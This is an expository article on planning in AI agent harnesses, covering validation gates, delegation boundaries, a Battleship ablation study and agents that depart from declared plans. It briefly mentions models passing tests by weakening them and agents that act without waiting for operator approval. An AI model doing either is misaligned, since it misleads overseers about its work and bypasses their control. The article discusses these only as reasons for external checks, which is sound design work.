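# Planning as a function of the agent harness: task state, validation gates and delegation boundaries

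## What an agent harness is, and the claim that planning belongs to it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. On its own, it answers one request at a time, keeps no record between calls, and cannot open a file or send a message. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task ends. The *agent harness* is the software around the model that makes this loop possible. It supplies the model with context, stores records, runs tools, checks results and determines when the loop stops.

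The word "harness" came from horse tack by way of software testing, where a test harness runs a program and measures it from outside. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) describes an agent harness as something that controls and corrects the work while it is under way. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, note that the term still has no settled definition. Their definition excludes the model's weights and training data, as well as the thing the agent works on, such as a body of code. They list eight components, starting with "orchestration and planning".

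Planning means working out which steps lead from the present situation to a goal, and in what order. A *monolithic planner* is one model that, in a single prompt or loop, determines what is true, what to do, what went wrong and when the task is done. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a single model with one large prompt must handle every user request, tool call and piece of reasoning. Many designers now spread the work across the harness. People disagree about whether this makes agents more reliable and whether the planning has really moved to the harness.

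### One task in the loop

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test for a function that reads dates. The developer is the *operator*, the person who sets the task and can approve, correct or stop the work. The harness builds the first prompt from the request, a description of the available tools and any standing notes about the project. The model replies with a short plan to run the test, find the cause of the failure, edit the function and run the whole test suite. At this point the plan is only text in the model's context, which is the text the model can read at one time.

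A simple harness leaves the plan in the model's context. A more elaborate one copies it into a file or task list, so the plan survives when the harness has to shorten a full context. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that record milestones, acceptance criteria, test commands and recovery rules in a file called PLAN.md. The agent reloads the file after a break in the session, and people can review it.

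The model then proposes to run the test. The harness checks that the command is allowed, runs it and adds the output to the context. The error message points to two-digit years, so the model proposes an edit. The *executor* is the part of the system that carries out plan steps by choosing and running actions. Here the planning model is also the executor, and the harness runs the actions it chooses. Other designs use a second model as the executor.

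After the edit, the date test passes, but the full suite has a new failure in the invoice code, so the plan needs another step. The model may add that step itself based on the test output, or the harness may block the edit from being marked as done and send the failure back to the model.

Finally, the model signals that it has finished. The harness can accept this or rerun the test suite on a clean copy of the code with the original test files, which guards against a model that made the test pass by weakening it. The complete sequence of actions and observations in a run is its *trajectory*. In this run, the model wrote the plan, the harness stored it, a test program checked the work, and all three contributed to the revision.

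### Task state, gates and delegation boundaries

*Task state* is the record of which steps of a task are done, open, blocked or cancelled, and what each depends on. In the simplest agents it exists only in the conversation history, and the model has to work it out afresh at every step. A harness can hold it as data instead. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference architecture, defines a plan as an object with four parts:

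P = (V, E, φ, ω)

V is the set of steps, E the dependencies between them, φ the constraints and preconditions on steps, and ω the rules for recovery, escalation and termination. The system records what ran separately from the plan, so an auditor can compare the two. A "done" entry in this record may rest on the model's own statement or on a *receipt*, which is evidence that the action itself produced, such as a reference number or a test result.

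A *validation gate* is a check that must pass before an action runs, a step counts as done or a result is delivered. The *verifier* is the program or model that performs the check. What a gate can achieve depends on where it is placed.

A gate before an action can prevent irreversible harm, such as a deletion or a payment. In the AOS design, a plan "is not authorization to execute", and the system must attach policy and authority decisions to it before execution. Because the action has not happened yet, the verifier can judge only the proposal.

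Between steps, the verifier can check actual output. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a harness that divides a data task into fixed states (load the data, validate it, calculate, write the report). A validator checks the shape and type of each output before the next state begins, but these checks would not catch a wrong number of the right type.

A gate before release judges the agent's work as a whole. In one configuration in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier reads the completed dialogue and accepts or rejects the agent's claim to have finished. The agent has already acted by then, so a rejection can only keep a bad result from being counted as a good one. A *false pass* occurs when a system accepts a task as complete although its result is wrong.

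People as well as programs can take these positions. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, find three common arrangements in working systems: an operator approves each consequential action beforehand, reviews results afterwards, or steps in only when the harness detects a sign of risk.

An agent may also hand part of a task to another agent, called a *subagent*. The *delegation boundary* sets what the subagent is told about the task, what it may do and what it must return. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, sets a strict boundary for its planning subagent. The subagent may inspect data but has no subagents of its own, returns its plan as structured text and may never declare the whole task complete. The harness enforces part of this boundary by withholding the tool for claiming completion and any tool with "write" in its name. Another part is only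 an instruction in the prompt to prefer reading over writing. Gertler and colleagues make the general point that a model may fail to follow written instructions, so a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion.

### Earlier work on planning with language models

The common form of the agent loop comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which let the model either act on its environment or write a "thought" at each step. A thought, such as a plan, progress note or correction, changes nothing outside the model, but it joins the context and influences later steps. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the method beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 and 10 percentage points respectively. In a sample of its failures on a question-answering test, 47% were reasoning errors, a category that included the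 method's characteristic fault of repeating earlier thoughts and actions.

*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) prompts the model to plan first by dividing a problem into subtasks, and then to carry them out. In both methods the plan is text, and nothing outside the model enforces it. It is also uncertain how much the text contributed to the results. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced ReAct's results to the close similarity between the prompt's worked examples and the test tasks.

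Stricter tests came from automated planning, an older branch of AI. A classical planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. In Blocksworld, the standard example, a hand restacks blocks. The hand must be holding a block to put it down, and is empty afterwards. A program can apply these rules to any proposed plan and check whether it reaches the goal, so nobody has to judge whether the plan looks sensible. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark of such problems and found that language models performed poorly on it.

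*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reported that on average about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without error and reached the goal. The best model in the comparison, Claude 3 Opus, solved 59% of 600 Blocksworld problems without a worked example. It solved none when the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names, which makes no difference to a classical planner. The researchers concluded that the models were retrieving plans that resembled familiar ones rather than working plans out.

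One response was to pair the model with a planning program. In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 translates a problem into a formal planning language, a classical planner solves it, and GPT-4 translates the solution back. The combination found optimal plans for 90% of Blocksworld problems, compared with 15 to 20% for GPT-4 alone. It needed a human expert to describe the possible actions and a worked example of the translation. Without the example, it solved none. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a looser combination, LLM-Modulo, in which the model suggests a plan, external critics test it, and the model uses their feedback to try again. If the critics are sound, any plan that passes is correct, but whether the system finds such a plan depends on the model.

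All these scores come from models released between 2022 and 2024 and don't show what current models can do. Even those older models could plan better than the first tests showed. Sel, Jia and Jin scored above human baselines on planning benchmarks with an improved prompting method and no external checker in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025).

### Three claims about planning and the harness

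The claim that planning belongs to the harness may mean that the harness changes results, that it does most of the planning, or that builders should put planning there. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

The best-supported claim is that the harness changes results. The harness determines what input a model receives and which of its actions are carried out, so the same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile-software tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one coding harness and 12% in another. But a gap like that cannot be attributed to planning, because two harnesses also differ in their tools, their handling of context and the amount of computation they use. *Beyond the Model* (2026) lists planning as one component alongside tools, context and memory, and subagents. Separating their contributions requires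 an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or replaces one component and measures the difference.

The claim that the harness does most of the planning has to be tested with such experiments, and it is truer of some systems than others. It plainly holds for LLM+P, where the classical planner does the searching and the model translates. It is doubtful in the test-repair example, because the model generated nearly every step and the harness mainly kept the list. Many production systems are harder to judge than either because, according to *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026), they mix belief tracking, planning, reflection and revision in a single prompt-driven loop, which makes it hard to tell which part caused the agent to succeed or fail.

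Several surveys from 2026 assign planning to the harness, but they do so by classification. Fu and colleagues call planning "a form of *harness control*" and sort the methods for coding agents into four types:

- Linear decomposition commits the agent to one sequence of steps.
- Structure-grounded planning derives the steps from something like a map of dependencies in the code.
- Search-based planning explores several candidate paths and can back out of a poor one.
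- Orchestration-based planning has no single plan at its centre, and the order of work emerges from how the harness passes tasks and failures between specialised roles.

Zhou and colleagues place planning within a wider movement they call externalisation. A shopping list replaces the task of recalling items with the easier task of recognising them, without improving anyone's memory, and they argue that a good harness changes a model's task in the same way. They predict that plans will become "first-class harness objects" that persist, that people can inspect and that agents can share. In most current agents, they say, the plan disappears when the context resets.

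*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model paired with a harness. The harness contains a control loop that governs delegation and stopping, and a store that keeps the plans, but the paper also lists planning among the things the model supplies. Fu and colleagues count ReAct as a forerunner of harness planning, although in ReAct the model writes the plan into its own context. If the term is used this broadly, the claim that the harness plans is true almost by definition. None of these surveys tests whether planning works better outside the model, and Fu and colleagues concede that reported gains from planning depend heavily on the agent's feedback, tools and budget, and may not reflect better problem-solving.

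The case for putting planning in the harness rests largely on persistence, review and enforcement, so it would hold even if the model were a much better planner than the harness. A plan in a file outlives the context that produced it. A reviewer can read it, and a program can block a step until its prerequisites are complete. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) describes agents that are told to write a plan and wait for approval, but write the plan and then carry it out without waiting. A harness can prevent this by withholding the tools until the operator approves.

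Plans and rules stored outside the model take up context, add delay and can distract the model from the task. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend moving out of the model whatever changes often, serves many tasks or needs an audit trail, and leaving in it whatever is stable, quick and general.

### The view that models will absorb the work

The rival position is that planning ability sits in the model and that much of the harness compensates for the model's temporary weaknesses. Training methods give this view some support. Guo and colleagues describe how developers use reinforcement learning in interactive environments to teach models to plan, use tools, check intermediate results and recover from errors, all of which earlier systems handled with software outside the model. Zhou and colleagues accept that models take over some of the harness's work as they improve: a model that reliably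 produces well-formed output needs less format checking, and one with a longer usable context can manage with a simpler memory. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has removed parts of its harness for building applications as the models improved.

Guo and colleagues answer that training changes how work is divided between the model and the harness, but that the harness still has to provide access to the environment, stored state and safety controls. Liu considers this an open empirical question but expects demands on the harness to grow, because people give better models more ambitious work. The evidence offered for this is thin. It includes a score of 15% for GPT-4 with plugins on GAIA, a test of general assistants on which people scored 92%. A result from GPT-4 cannot show what a much stronger model would still need from a harness.

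The two sides are partly talking about different functions. Dividing up a goal, remembering what remains and noticing a failure are skills that a better model can take over from the harness. An operator's approval or a bank's reference number is useful because it comes from outside the model. If a model approves its own payments, the operator has no approval gate, however good the model's judgement is. Zhou and colleagues make the related point that training makes a behaviour more probable, while a rule in the harness applies every time.

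The comparison is also hard to run because developers train models together with particular harnesses, as Gertler and colleagues note. Removing the harness may therefore remove the conditions in which the model learned to plan.

### How errors add up over a long task

A *long-horizon task* needs many dependent steps, often over hours or days. Liu calculates that if each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 100-step task succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 500 steps, the probability falls below 1%.

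Now put a gate after every step. Suppose that it catches 80% of errors and allows one retry, which again succeeds 99% of the time. A step then ends well if it was right at the first attempt, or if it was wrong, the gate caught it and the retry worked:

0.99 + (0.01 × 0.80 × 0.99) = 0.99792

Over 100 steps this gives 0.99792¹⁰⁰, or about 81%. A fallible check more than doubles the success rate without any change to the model. In nearly all the runs that still fail, the gate missed the error, so they end as false passes unless a later check finds it.

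The result assumes that errors are independent, steps are reversible, and the gate never rejects correct work. The table shows what happens when these assumptions fail. Its last row assumes that the run stops if the gate rejects the same step twice.

| Conditions | Success per step | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 99% | 37% |
| Gate catches 80% of errors, one retry | 99.8% | 81% |
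| Same gate, but the retry never repairs the error | 99% | 37% |
| Same gate, but it also rejects 5% of correct work | 99.5% | 58% |

A retry doesn't fix an error when the action was irreversible, or when the model misunderstood the task and makes the same mistake again. In these cases the gate doesn't raise the success rate. It still helps somewhat with auditing, because most of the failed runs now stop at a rejected step where the operator can see the problem.

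Liu adds that success falls even faster when errors are positively correlated. If the average stays at 99% per step, the opposite is usually true, because errors that cluster in the same runs leave more of the other runs error-free. Correlation does harm at the gate, where a second attempt may repeat the first mistake and a verifier built on the same model may miss it. The calculation also assumes that the plan is right, but a hundred correct steps towards the wrong goal would pass every gate.

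## A Battleship player whose planner is taken apart layer by layer

The calculations for gates and retries use assumed error rates. In *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (April 2026), Sungwoo Jung and Seonil Son ran an ablation on a harness that plays Battleship to measure what its planner and gate contribute. Their best configuration won 74% of its games without calling a language model. A mid-sized reasoning model with no planner won 78%.

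### The game and the four layers

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) introduces Collaborative Battleship, a game for studying how people and models gather information. A player called the Captain looks for ships hidden on a grid. On each turn, the Captain either fires at a cell or asks a yes-or-no question to a partner who can see the whole board.

Jung and Son's version has an 8 by 8 board with 14 ship cells and allows 40 shots and 15 questions. The agent wins if it completes the game before its shots run out. Observations are wrong 10% of the time. In the original game, only the partner's answers were unreliable, but Jung and Son describe the hit and miss reports as noisy too.

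They built the harness in four layers, each added on top of the last:

- **Belief tracking** keeps 500 possible boards that fit the observations so far. The agent fires at the cell most likely to hold a ship and asks no questions.
- **Declarative planning** simulates each candidate shot or question one step ahead and ranks them by how far they should narrow down the possible boards.
- **Symbolic reflection** monitors how well the agent's expectations match events, and can change its strategy by applying one of several ready-made revisions.
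- **Model revision** lets a language model write the change instead.

Grand and colleagues' update rule allows for unreliable answers. With 10% noise, when the answer is "yes", the program multiplies the weight of every board where "yes" is the correct answer by 0.9 and the weight of every other board by 0.1. It then rescales the weights to sum to one. If the two groups of boards had equal total weight before the answer, the first group now holds 90% of the probability.

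Firing at the most likely cell works well when a ship is in roughly the same place on most of the remaining boards. When its position varies widely, the most likely cell is barely better than its neighbours, and a miss there rules out little. The planning layer lets the agent ask a question at that point. The layer divides the question budget between an early phase, which narrows the search to a region, and a late phase, which finishes off ships that the agent has partly found.

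### Measuring what a layer contributes

Jung and Son define the marginal contribution of a component as the performance of the harness with it minus the performance without it:

Δᵢ = Φ(H) − Φ(H₋ᵢ)

H is the whole harness, Φ is its score, and H₋ᵢ is the same harness with component i removed or replaced by something neutral.

This quantity has no clear value when one prompt does everything. Suppose a researcher uses a single prompt to tell a model to judge where the ships are, choose a shot, comment on its last mistake and adjust its strategy. If the researcher deletes the line about mistakes, the model may also choose different shots, because it generates its whole reply from the same text. The researcher then can't attribute the change in score to reflection alone.

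Jung and Son put each layer in separate code. The agent's state changes only through explicit updates, every action has a stated precondition, and the language they use has no general loops. Switching off revision therefore can't alter the belief code by accident.

The experiment nevertheless measures something narrower than the formula describes. It adds the layers in one fixed order and never removes planning from the complete harness, so its figure for planning is what planning adds to belief tracking alone. Every configuration includes belief tracking, so the experiment gives no figure for what that layer contributes.

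The order can matter a great deal. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, dealt with this by testing all 16 combinations of four agent modules (planning, reasoning, action and reflection). They then calculated each module's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a component's contribution over every order in which it could join the others:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

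The sum runs over every set S of the other components, v is the score of a set, and n is the number of components. Ming Liu (2026) applied the same measure to five prompt-based components in *More Is Not Always Better*. Adding reflection to tool use lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a question-answering test by 0.072 and raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score by the same amount. Planning, which here was only an instruction to split the task into subgoals, lowered the smaller model's score on average. The choice of components made almost no difference with Claude Haiku 4.5, the strongest model in the study.

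Testing every combination of layers would be awkward in Battleship, because the planner has nothing to simulate without a belief about the board. But a run with every layer except planning would have been possible in principle and would have matched the definition.

### The revision gate

The reflection layer keeps two running errors. One measures how far the agent's predictions miss, and the other how badly its probabilities are calibrated, meaning how poorly they match what happens. Confidence is

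c = 1 − ½(prediction error + calibration error)

With errors of 0.4 and 0.3, confidence is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, which is below the default threshold of 0.72. Low confidence alone doesn't open the gate. Three other conditions must hold:

- Confidence has been low for at least two turns in a row.
- The cooldown of three turns since the last revision has run out.
- A simulation predicts that the revised strategy will score at least 0.01 better than the current one.

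The program computes all four conditions, so the harness never relies on a model's self-reported confidence. Once the gate opens, the symbolic version applies a ready-made change, such as concentrating the search on one region. The model version can request a change from a language model, and uses a ready-made one if the reply doesn't follow the required format.

The log of one game shows the mechanism at work. With revision on, the gate opened on turns 2, 12 and 15 and the agent won. With revision off, it used all 40 shots and lost. Jung and Son give the scores as F1, which combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship cells found. For h hits in m shots on this board,

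F1 = 2h / (14 + m)

The win scored 0.609, which corresponds to finding all 14 cells in 32 shots. The loss scored 0.333, or 9 cells in 40 shots. The harness records each revision and the turn on which it ran, so a reviewer can trace a change in play to a particular rule.

On other boards, revision lowered F1. Its effect ranged from +0.140 on one board to −0.148 on another and averaged −0.001. Jung and Son found that revision helped when the agent had been confused for several turns but hurt when confidence dipped only briefly.

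The running averages make such mistakes easy. Each new turn counts for a quarter of the average. Suppose both averages stand at 0.2, so that confidence is 0.80, and one bad turn produces errors of 0.7. Both averages rise to 0.325 and confidence falls to 0.675. If errors return to 0.2 on the next turn, the averages fall only to about 0.294 and confidence recovers to 0.706, still under the threshold. The gate therefore counts two low turns in a row, although only one went badly.

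Jung and Son conclude that the mechanism works but needs better calibration. Their chart makes the evidence for two distinct kinds of board look stronger than it is. The chart covers only 12 of the 18 boards, which they recovered from lists of the largest gains and losses, so boards where revision made little difference are probably missing. Each board also had only three games per setting, so some of the spread must be chance.

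### Results over 54 games

Each configuration played 18 boards three times. The table also includes four models that chose every shot and question themselves, without a belief tracker or a planning rule.

| Player | Turns with a model call | Games won | Win rate | Average F1 | Average questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief tracking only | 0% | 27 | 50.0% | 0.522 | 0.0 |
| With planning | 0% | 40 | 74.1% | 0.539 | 11.9 |
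| With reflection installed, off | 0% | 31 | 57.4% | 0.552 | 8.0 |
| With reflection installed, on | 0% | 30 | 55.6% | 0.551 | 8.0 |
| With model revision | 4.3% | 29 | 53.7% | 0.557 | 8.9 |
| gemma3n:e4b alone | 100% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.263 | 14.2 |
| Llama-4-Scout alone | 100% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.353 | 14.8 |
| gpt-5-nano alone | 100% | 16 | 29.6% | 0.459 | 12.4 |
| gpt-5-mini alone | 100% | 42 | 77.8% | 0.565 | 14.2 |

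Jung and Son decided in advance that the layer that raised the win rate most would count as doing the "heavy lifting". Planning clearly met that criterion, with 13 more wins than belief tracking alone. F1 rose by only 0.017, so planning mainly turned narrow losses into wins.

When Jung and Son installed the reflection layer but left it switched off, the agent won nine fewer games, which erased most of that gain. Reflection can't have caused the drop, because it never ran. Separate code protected the layers from accidental interference, but Jung and Son had also changed the question policy at the same step. They split the budget into three phases instead of two and added a threshold for when to stop exploring, and the agent asked about four fewer questions per game. They acknowledge this confound and leave a run with a fixed question policy to future work.

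The complete harness won 29 games, two more than belief tracking alone. Comparing only these first and last configurations would suggest that planning, reflection and model revision together contributed almost nothing.

Jung and Son report that the model ran on 4.3% of turns, but they had set the confidence threshold to 1.0 instead of 0.72. Confidence is below 1.0 whenever either running error is above zero, so this setting practically removes the confidence test and leaves the other three conditions to limit revisions. In a smaller trial of 18 games with the threshold at 0.72, the model ran on 1.1% of turns. The rate therefore depends at least as much on how the designers set the gate as on how often the agent needed help.

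The effect of those calls is uncertain too. In the 18-game trial, the player won 61.1% of games at the 1.0 setting and 50.0% with the gate closed, but over 54 games it won slightly fewer at 1.0 than with the gate closed. The model was a small version of Gemma 4 running on a local machine, and nobody tested a stronger one behind the gate.

That omission matters because gpt-5-mini, playing alone, won two more games than the planning layer and had the highest F1 in the table. A two-game difference is well within chance, so the two appear about equal. Jung and Son accept this and describe two ways to reach the same competence, one through explicit planning code and the other through a reasoning model called on every turn. The planning code is much cheaper to run because it needs no model calls. But the result shows only that a small model added little to a strategy that already worked without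 it, which gives little support to the broader idea that the model matters little once the harness is good enough.

### How firm the 24-point gain is

Jung and Son describe the 95% confidence intervals for belief tracking and planning as non-overlapping, but they overlap slightly (37.1–62.9% and 61.1–83.9%). This doesn't overturn the result. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is statistically significant, so the difference needs its own test.

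For 40 and 27 wins out of 54, the difference is 0.241 and its standard error, treating all the games as independent, is

√(0.741 × 0.259 / 54 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 54) ≈ 0.090

This gives a 95% interval for the gain of about 6 to 42 percentage points, and a two-sided p-value of about 0.01. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such approximations usually understate the uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. Fisher's exact test, which avoids the approximation, gives a p-value of about 0.02. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

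But the games aren't independent, because each board appears three times. If a board's layout suits the planner, all three games on it are likely to go well. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that ignoring such groups can make a result look much more precise than it is. In real benchmarks, the true standard errors were up to three times the naive ones. In the worst case, the three games on each board would always end the same way, and the 54 games would give only as much information as 18. The interval would then run from about −7 to +55 points.

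Both configurations played the same boards, though, which should narrow the interval. Miller recommends comparing two systems item by item, so that a board that is hard for both cancels out. The interval would then be wider if planning helped much more on some boards than on others, which the published totals for these two layers don't show. Reflection's effect varied greatly between boards, so planning's effect may also vary. Jung and Son could show whether it does by publishing the difference in wins for each board.

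### What the planning layer actually adds

Even if the 24-point gain were reliable, its cause would be unclear. The planning player asks about 12 questions per game and the belief-only player asks none, so the planning player also has much more information. Jung and Son reply that the planning player selects and times each question under a budget. It does, but they did not test a player that asked the same number of questions without choosing them carefully.

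Grand and colleagues' earlier experiment separates these effects better. Their players used F1 on a different set of boards, so the scores aren't directly comparable with Jung and Son's, but the steps between them are informative:

| Player in the original game | F1 |
|---|---|
| Program fires at the likeliest cell, no questions | 0.614 |
| Same firing rule, Llama-4-Scout asks its own questions | 0.685 |
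| Program picks the most informative of several questions from the model | 0.741 |
| Program also decides when to ask, by looking one step ahead | 0.764 |

Nearly half of the total gain came from having answers to the model's own questions. Choosing better questions added somewhat less, and looking ahead to decide between asking and firing added only 0.023. Belief tracking, which means keeping track of where the ships could be, mattered more than any of these and accounts for much of what looks like good planning in this game. A player firing at random scored 0.317, and Llama-4-Scout playing alone scored 0.367.

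GPT-5, a strong model, gained little from the extra machinery, scoring 0.716 alone and 0.722 when the program chose its questions and shots. Grand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may already apply effective versions of these strategies internally. This fits the view that models take over work once done by the harness. However, the program let Llama-4-Scout beat GPT-5 in 67% of simulated match-ups at about 1% of the cost.

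Battleship also suits a planning program unusually well. The rules are fixed, the ships don't move, and a computer can generate hundreds of possible boards and test an action on each. Jung and Son concede that their result may overstate what declarative planning would achieve elsewhere. Grand and colleagues note that their strategies depend on sampling possible states of the world, and that the sampler can be written by hand for Battleship but might have to be learned from data in other settings. They obtained similar gains on *Guess Who?*, but that game also has a known list of possibilities, which a coding agent looking for the cause of a failed test does not have.

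The planner's task is also narrower than in most agents. It chooses the next shot or question and looks one step ahead. It keeps no list of dependent steps, so the study can't show whether a harness helps an agent stick to a plan over hours of work.

Jung and Son's result is mainly evidence for a hand-written planner outside the model. People who understood the game wrote the simulation, the question budget and the ready-made revisions, and the planning layer won its games without a language model. This shows that an agent's planning need not happen inside a model, but LLM+P had already shown that with a classical planner.

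Grand and colleagues' design comes closer to planning shared across a system. The language model writes questions in English and translates them into short programs. The harness runs each program on the sampled boards, estimates how much the answer would reveal, and picks the best question. If every board gives the same answer, the question is useless and the harness can discard it. With this check, the share of useless questions from Llama-4-Scout fell from 18.5% to 0.2%. Jung and Son replaced these free-form questions with a fixed set about regions of the board, and they suspect this is one reason their agent scored lower than the original.

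## Plans that agents declare and do not follow

Jung and Son's planner was a program that chose every move, so the Battleship agent could not depart from its plan. Many other agents write their plans in ordinary language, and the model then chooses each action with the plan in its context. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) measured how often such agents follow their plans. They call a mismatch between a declared plan and its execution the *plan declaration–execution gap*. They also built a harness that controls the order of work, and tested whether it makes agents more successful.

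### Three conditions and four planning modes

Oota and colleagues ran the same tasks with the same model and available actions in three conditions. In one, the model has no plan and acts one step at a time in a ReAct loop. In another, the model first chooses a type of plan and writes one, and the harness adds it to the context of the same loop but doesn't make the model follow it.

The remaining condition is *planning-as-routing*. The model names one of four planning modes, and a fixed rule sends the task to an executor built for that mode. The executor has the model write a plan and then controls the order in which the model works through it. The modes are:

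- **Predefined:** The model writes the whole plan before acting and never revises it.
- **Sequential:** The model carries out one step at a time and may revise the remaining steps after each result.
- **Hierarchical:** The model divides the task into subgoals and the subgoals into smaller steps, which the harness hands to workers one by one.
- **Search:** The model writes up to four competing plans. The harness tries each one from a fresh start, and a model acting as judge picks the best attempt. The judge uses criteria written before the attempts began and never sees the benchmark's own score.

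Oota and colleagues drew tasks from four benchmarks: 134 from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores; 500 real software bugs to fix from SWE-bench Verified; 204 tasks on working copies of websites from WebArena; and 1,341 tasks based on recorded website visits from Mind2Web. They tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, but none of the strongest commercial models. They set a limit of 24 environment steps and blocked agents from running tests on SWE-bench, so agents there could not check whether their fixes worked.

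### One task in the hierarchical executor

Oota and colleagues give a sample hierarchical plan for putting a pepper shaker in a drawer. The executor first calls the model as an *orchestrator*, with instructions only to divide up the work. The orchestrator produces two subgoals, "acquire the pepper shaker" and "place it in the drawer", and marks each as needing further division.

Another call divides the first subgoal into "go to the countertop" and "take the pepper shaker". The harness assigns the countertop step to a worker, which is another call to the same model. The worker receives the original task, the step and the step's position in the plan. It looks around, gets a list of permitted actions, takes a few of them and reports in one sentence what it did. The harness then assigns the next step.

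Once the agent has the shaker, a separate call summarises the finished subgoal, and the process repeats with "go to the drawer", "open the drawer" and "put the pepper shaker in the drawer". A last call turns both summaries into a final answer.

The harness fixes the order in which it hands out steps, but workers have a lot of freedom in how they follow them. In their prompt, the step is "a HINT, not a rigid script", which they should ignore if the task needs something else. For example, if the shaker is in a cabinet, the worker can go there instead of to the countertop. This control is much looser than a gate that blocks a step until its prerequisites are complete.

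### How often agents kept to their plans

For runs with the plan in the prompt, Oota and colleagues wrote a program to compare the plan with the agent's actions. It discards any text that doesn't describe an action, then checks whether the remaining steps match the agent's actions in the same order. The agent may take extra actions in between, but one missing or misplaced step makes the whole run count as a departure from the plan.

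| Benchmark | Model | Average steps in plan | All runs that kept the plan | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 6–7 steps | Plans of 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 6.2 | 27.4% | 36.7% | 21.4% | 0.0% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 6.1 | 23.7% | 36.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4 | 7.6 | 21.5% | 49.6% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 4.8 | 44.6% | 39.2% | 31.2% | 10.0% |
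| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 4.8 | 36.1% | 31.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% |
| Mind2Web | Gemma-4 | 5.7 | 28.2% | 24.8% | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 4.6 | 25.4% | 25.6% | 15.5% | 21.2% |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6 | 4.8 | 23.5% | 22.3% | 13.6% | 5.9% |
| SWE-bench | Gemma-4 | 5.6 | 12.1% | 13.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 5.1 | 67.9% | 68.7% | 64.1% | 45.0% |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 6.7 | 42.2% | 59.1% | 39.7% | 18.4% |
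| WebArena | Gemma-4 | 5.6 | 61.4% | 65.9% | 53.9% | 52.3% |

On ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, agents followed their plans in 12.1% to 44.6% of runs. Oota and colleagues give a range of 22–45% in their abstract, but that range excludes Gemma's result on SWE-bench. Agents followed their plans more often on WebArena. Oota and colleagues attribute this to shorter plans, but the WebArena plans in the table are longer on average than those for Mind2Web and SWE-bench.

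Longer plans survived less often, partly because every step has to match. DeepSeek kept 36.7% of its 4–5-step plans on ALFWorld, consistent with an 80% chance of matching at each step (0.80^4.5 ≈ 0.37). At that rate, it would keep about 23% of its 6–7-step plans (0.80^6.5), close to the actual 21.4%. DeepSeek was therefore about as faithful per step on the longer plans as on the shorter ones. Gemma was less faithful per step on the longer plans. Its 49.6% on the shorter plans would predict about 36% on the longer ones, but it kept only 4.8%.

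Agents may fail to follow a declared plan because it loses influence as the context fills up. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) compared a model's internal computation with and without a planning exchange in its history. The exchange made a large difference at the first step after the plan and a much smaller one after a single action and observation. The main evidence comes from one family of Llama models in short text-based tasks, and a smaller difference doesn't mean that the model has lost the plan.

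Reminding agents of their plan helps them succeed, though perhaps not by making them follow it more closely. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for fixing software bugs. Repeating the plan every five steps improved success for all four models, but only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely as a result.

Oota and colleagues' figures probably overstate how often agents broke their declared plans. A sequential plan may change after every observation, but the program compares the agent's actions with the original plan. An agent that found a mug in an unexpected place and sensibly changed its next steps could therefore be counted as breaking its plan. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek chose the sequential mode for at least 107 of the 134 tasks in every set of runs.

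Agents seldom followed hierarchical or search plans. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek followed none of its few search plans and 11.4% of its hierarchical ones, while Qwen followed 4.6% of its hierarchical plans and Gemma 0.8%. But the hierarchical plans averaged 9 to 10 steps, about twice as many as the sequential plans, so the low rates could be due to the nested structure, the length, or both.

### How reliable the check is

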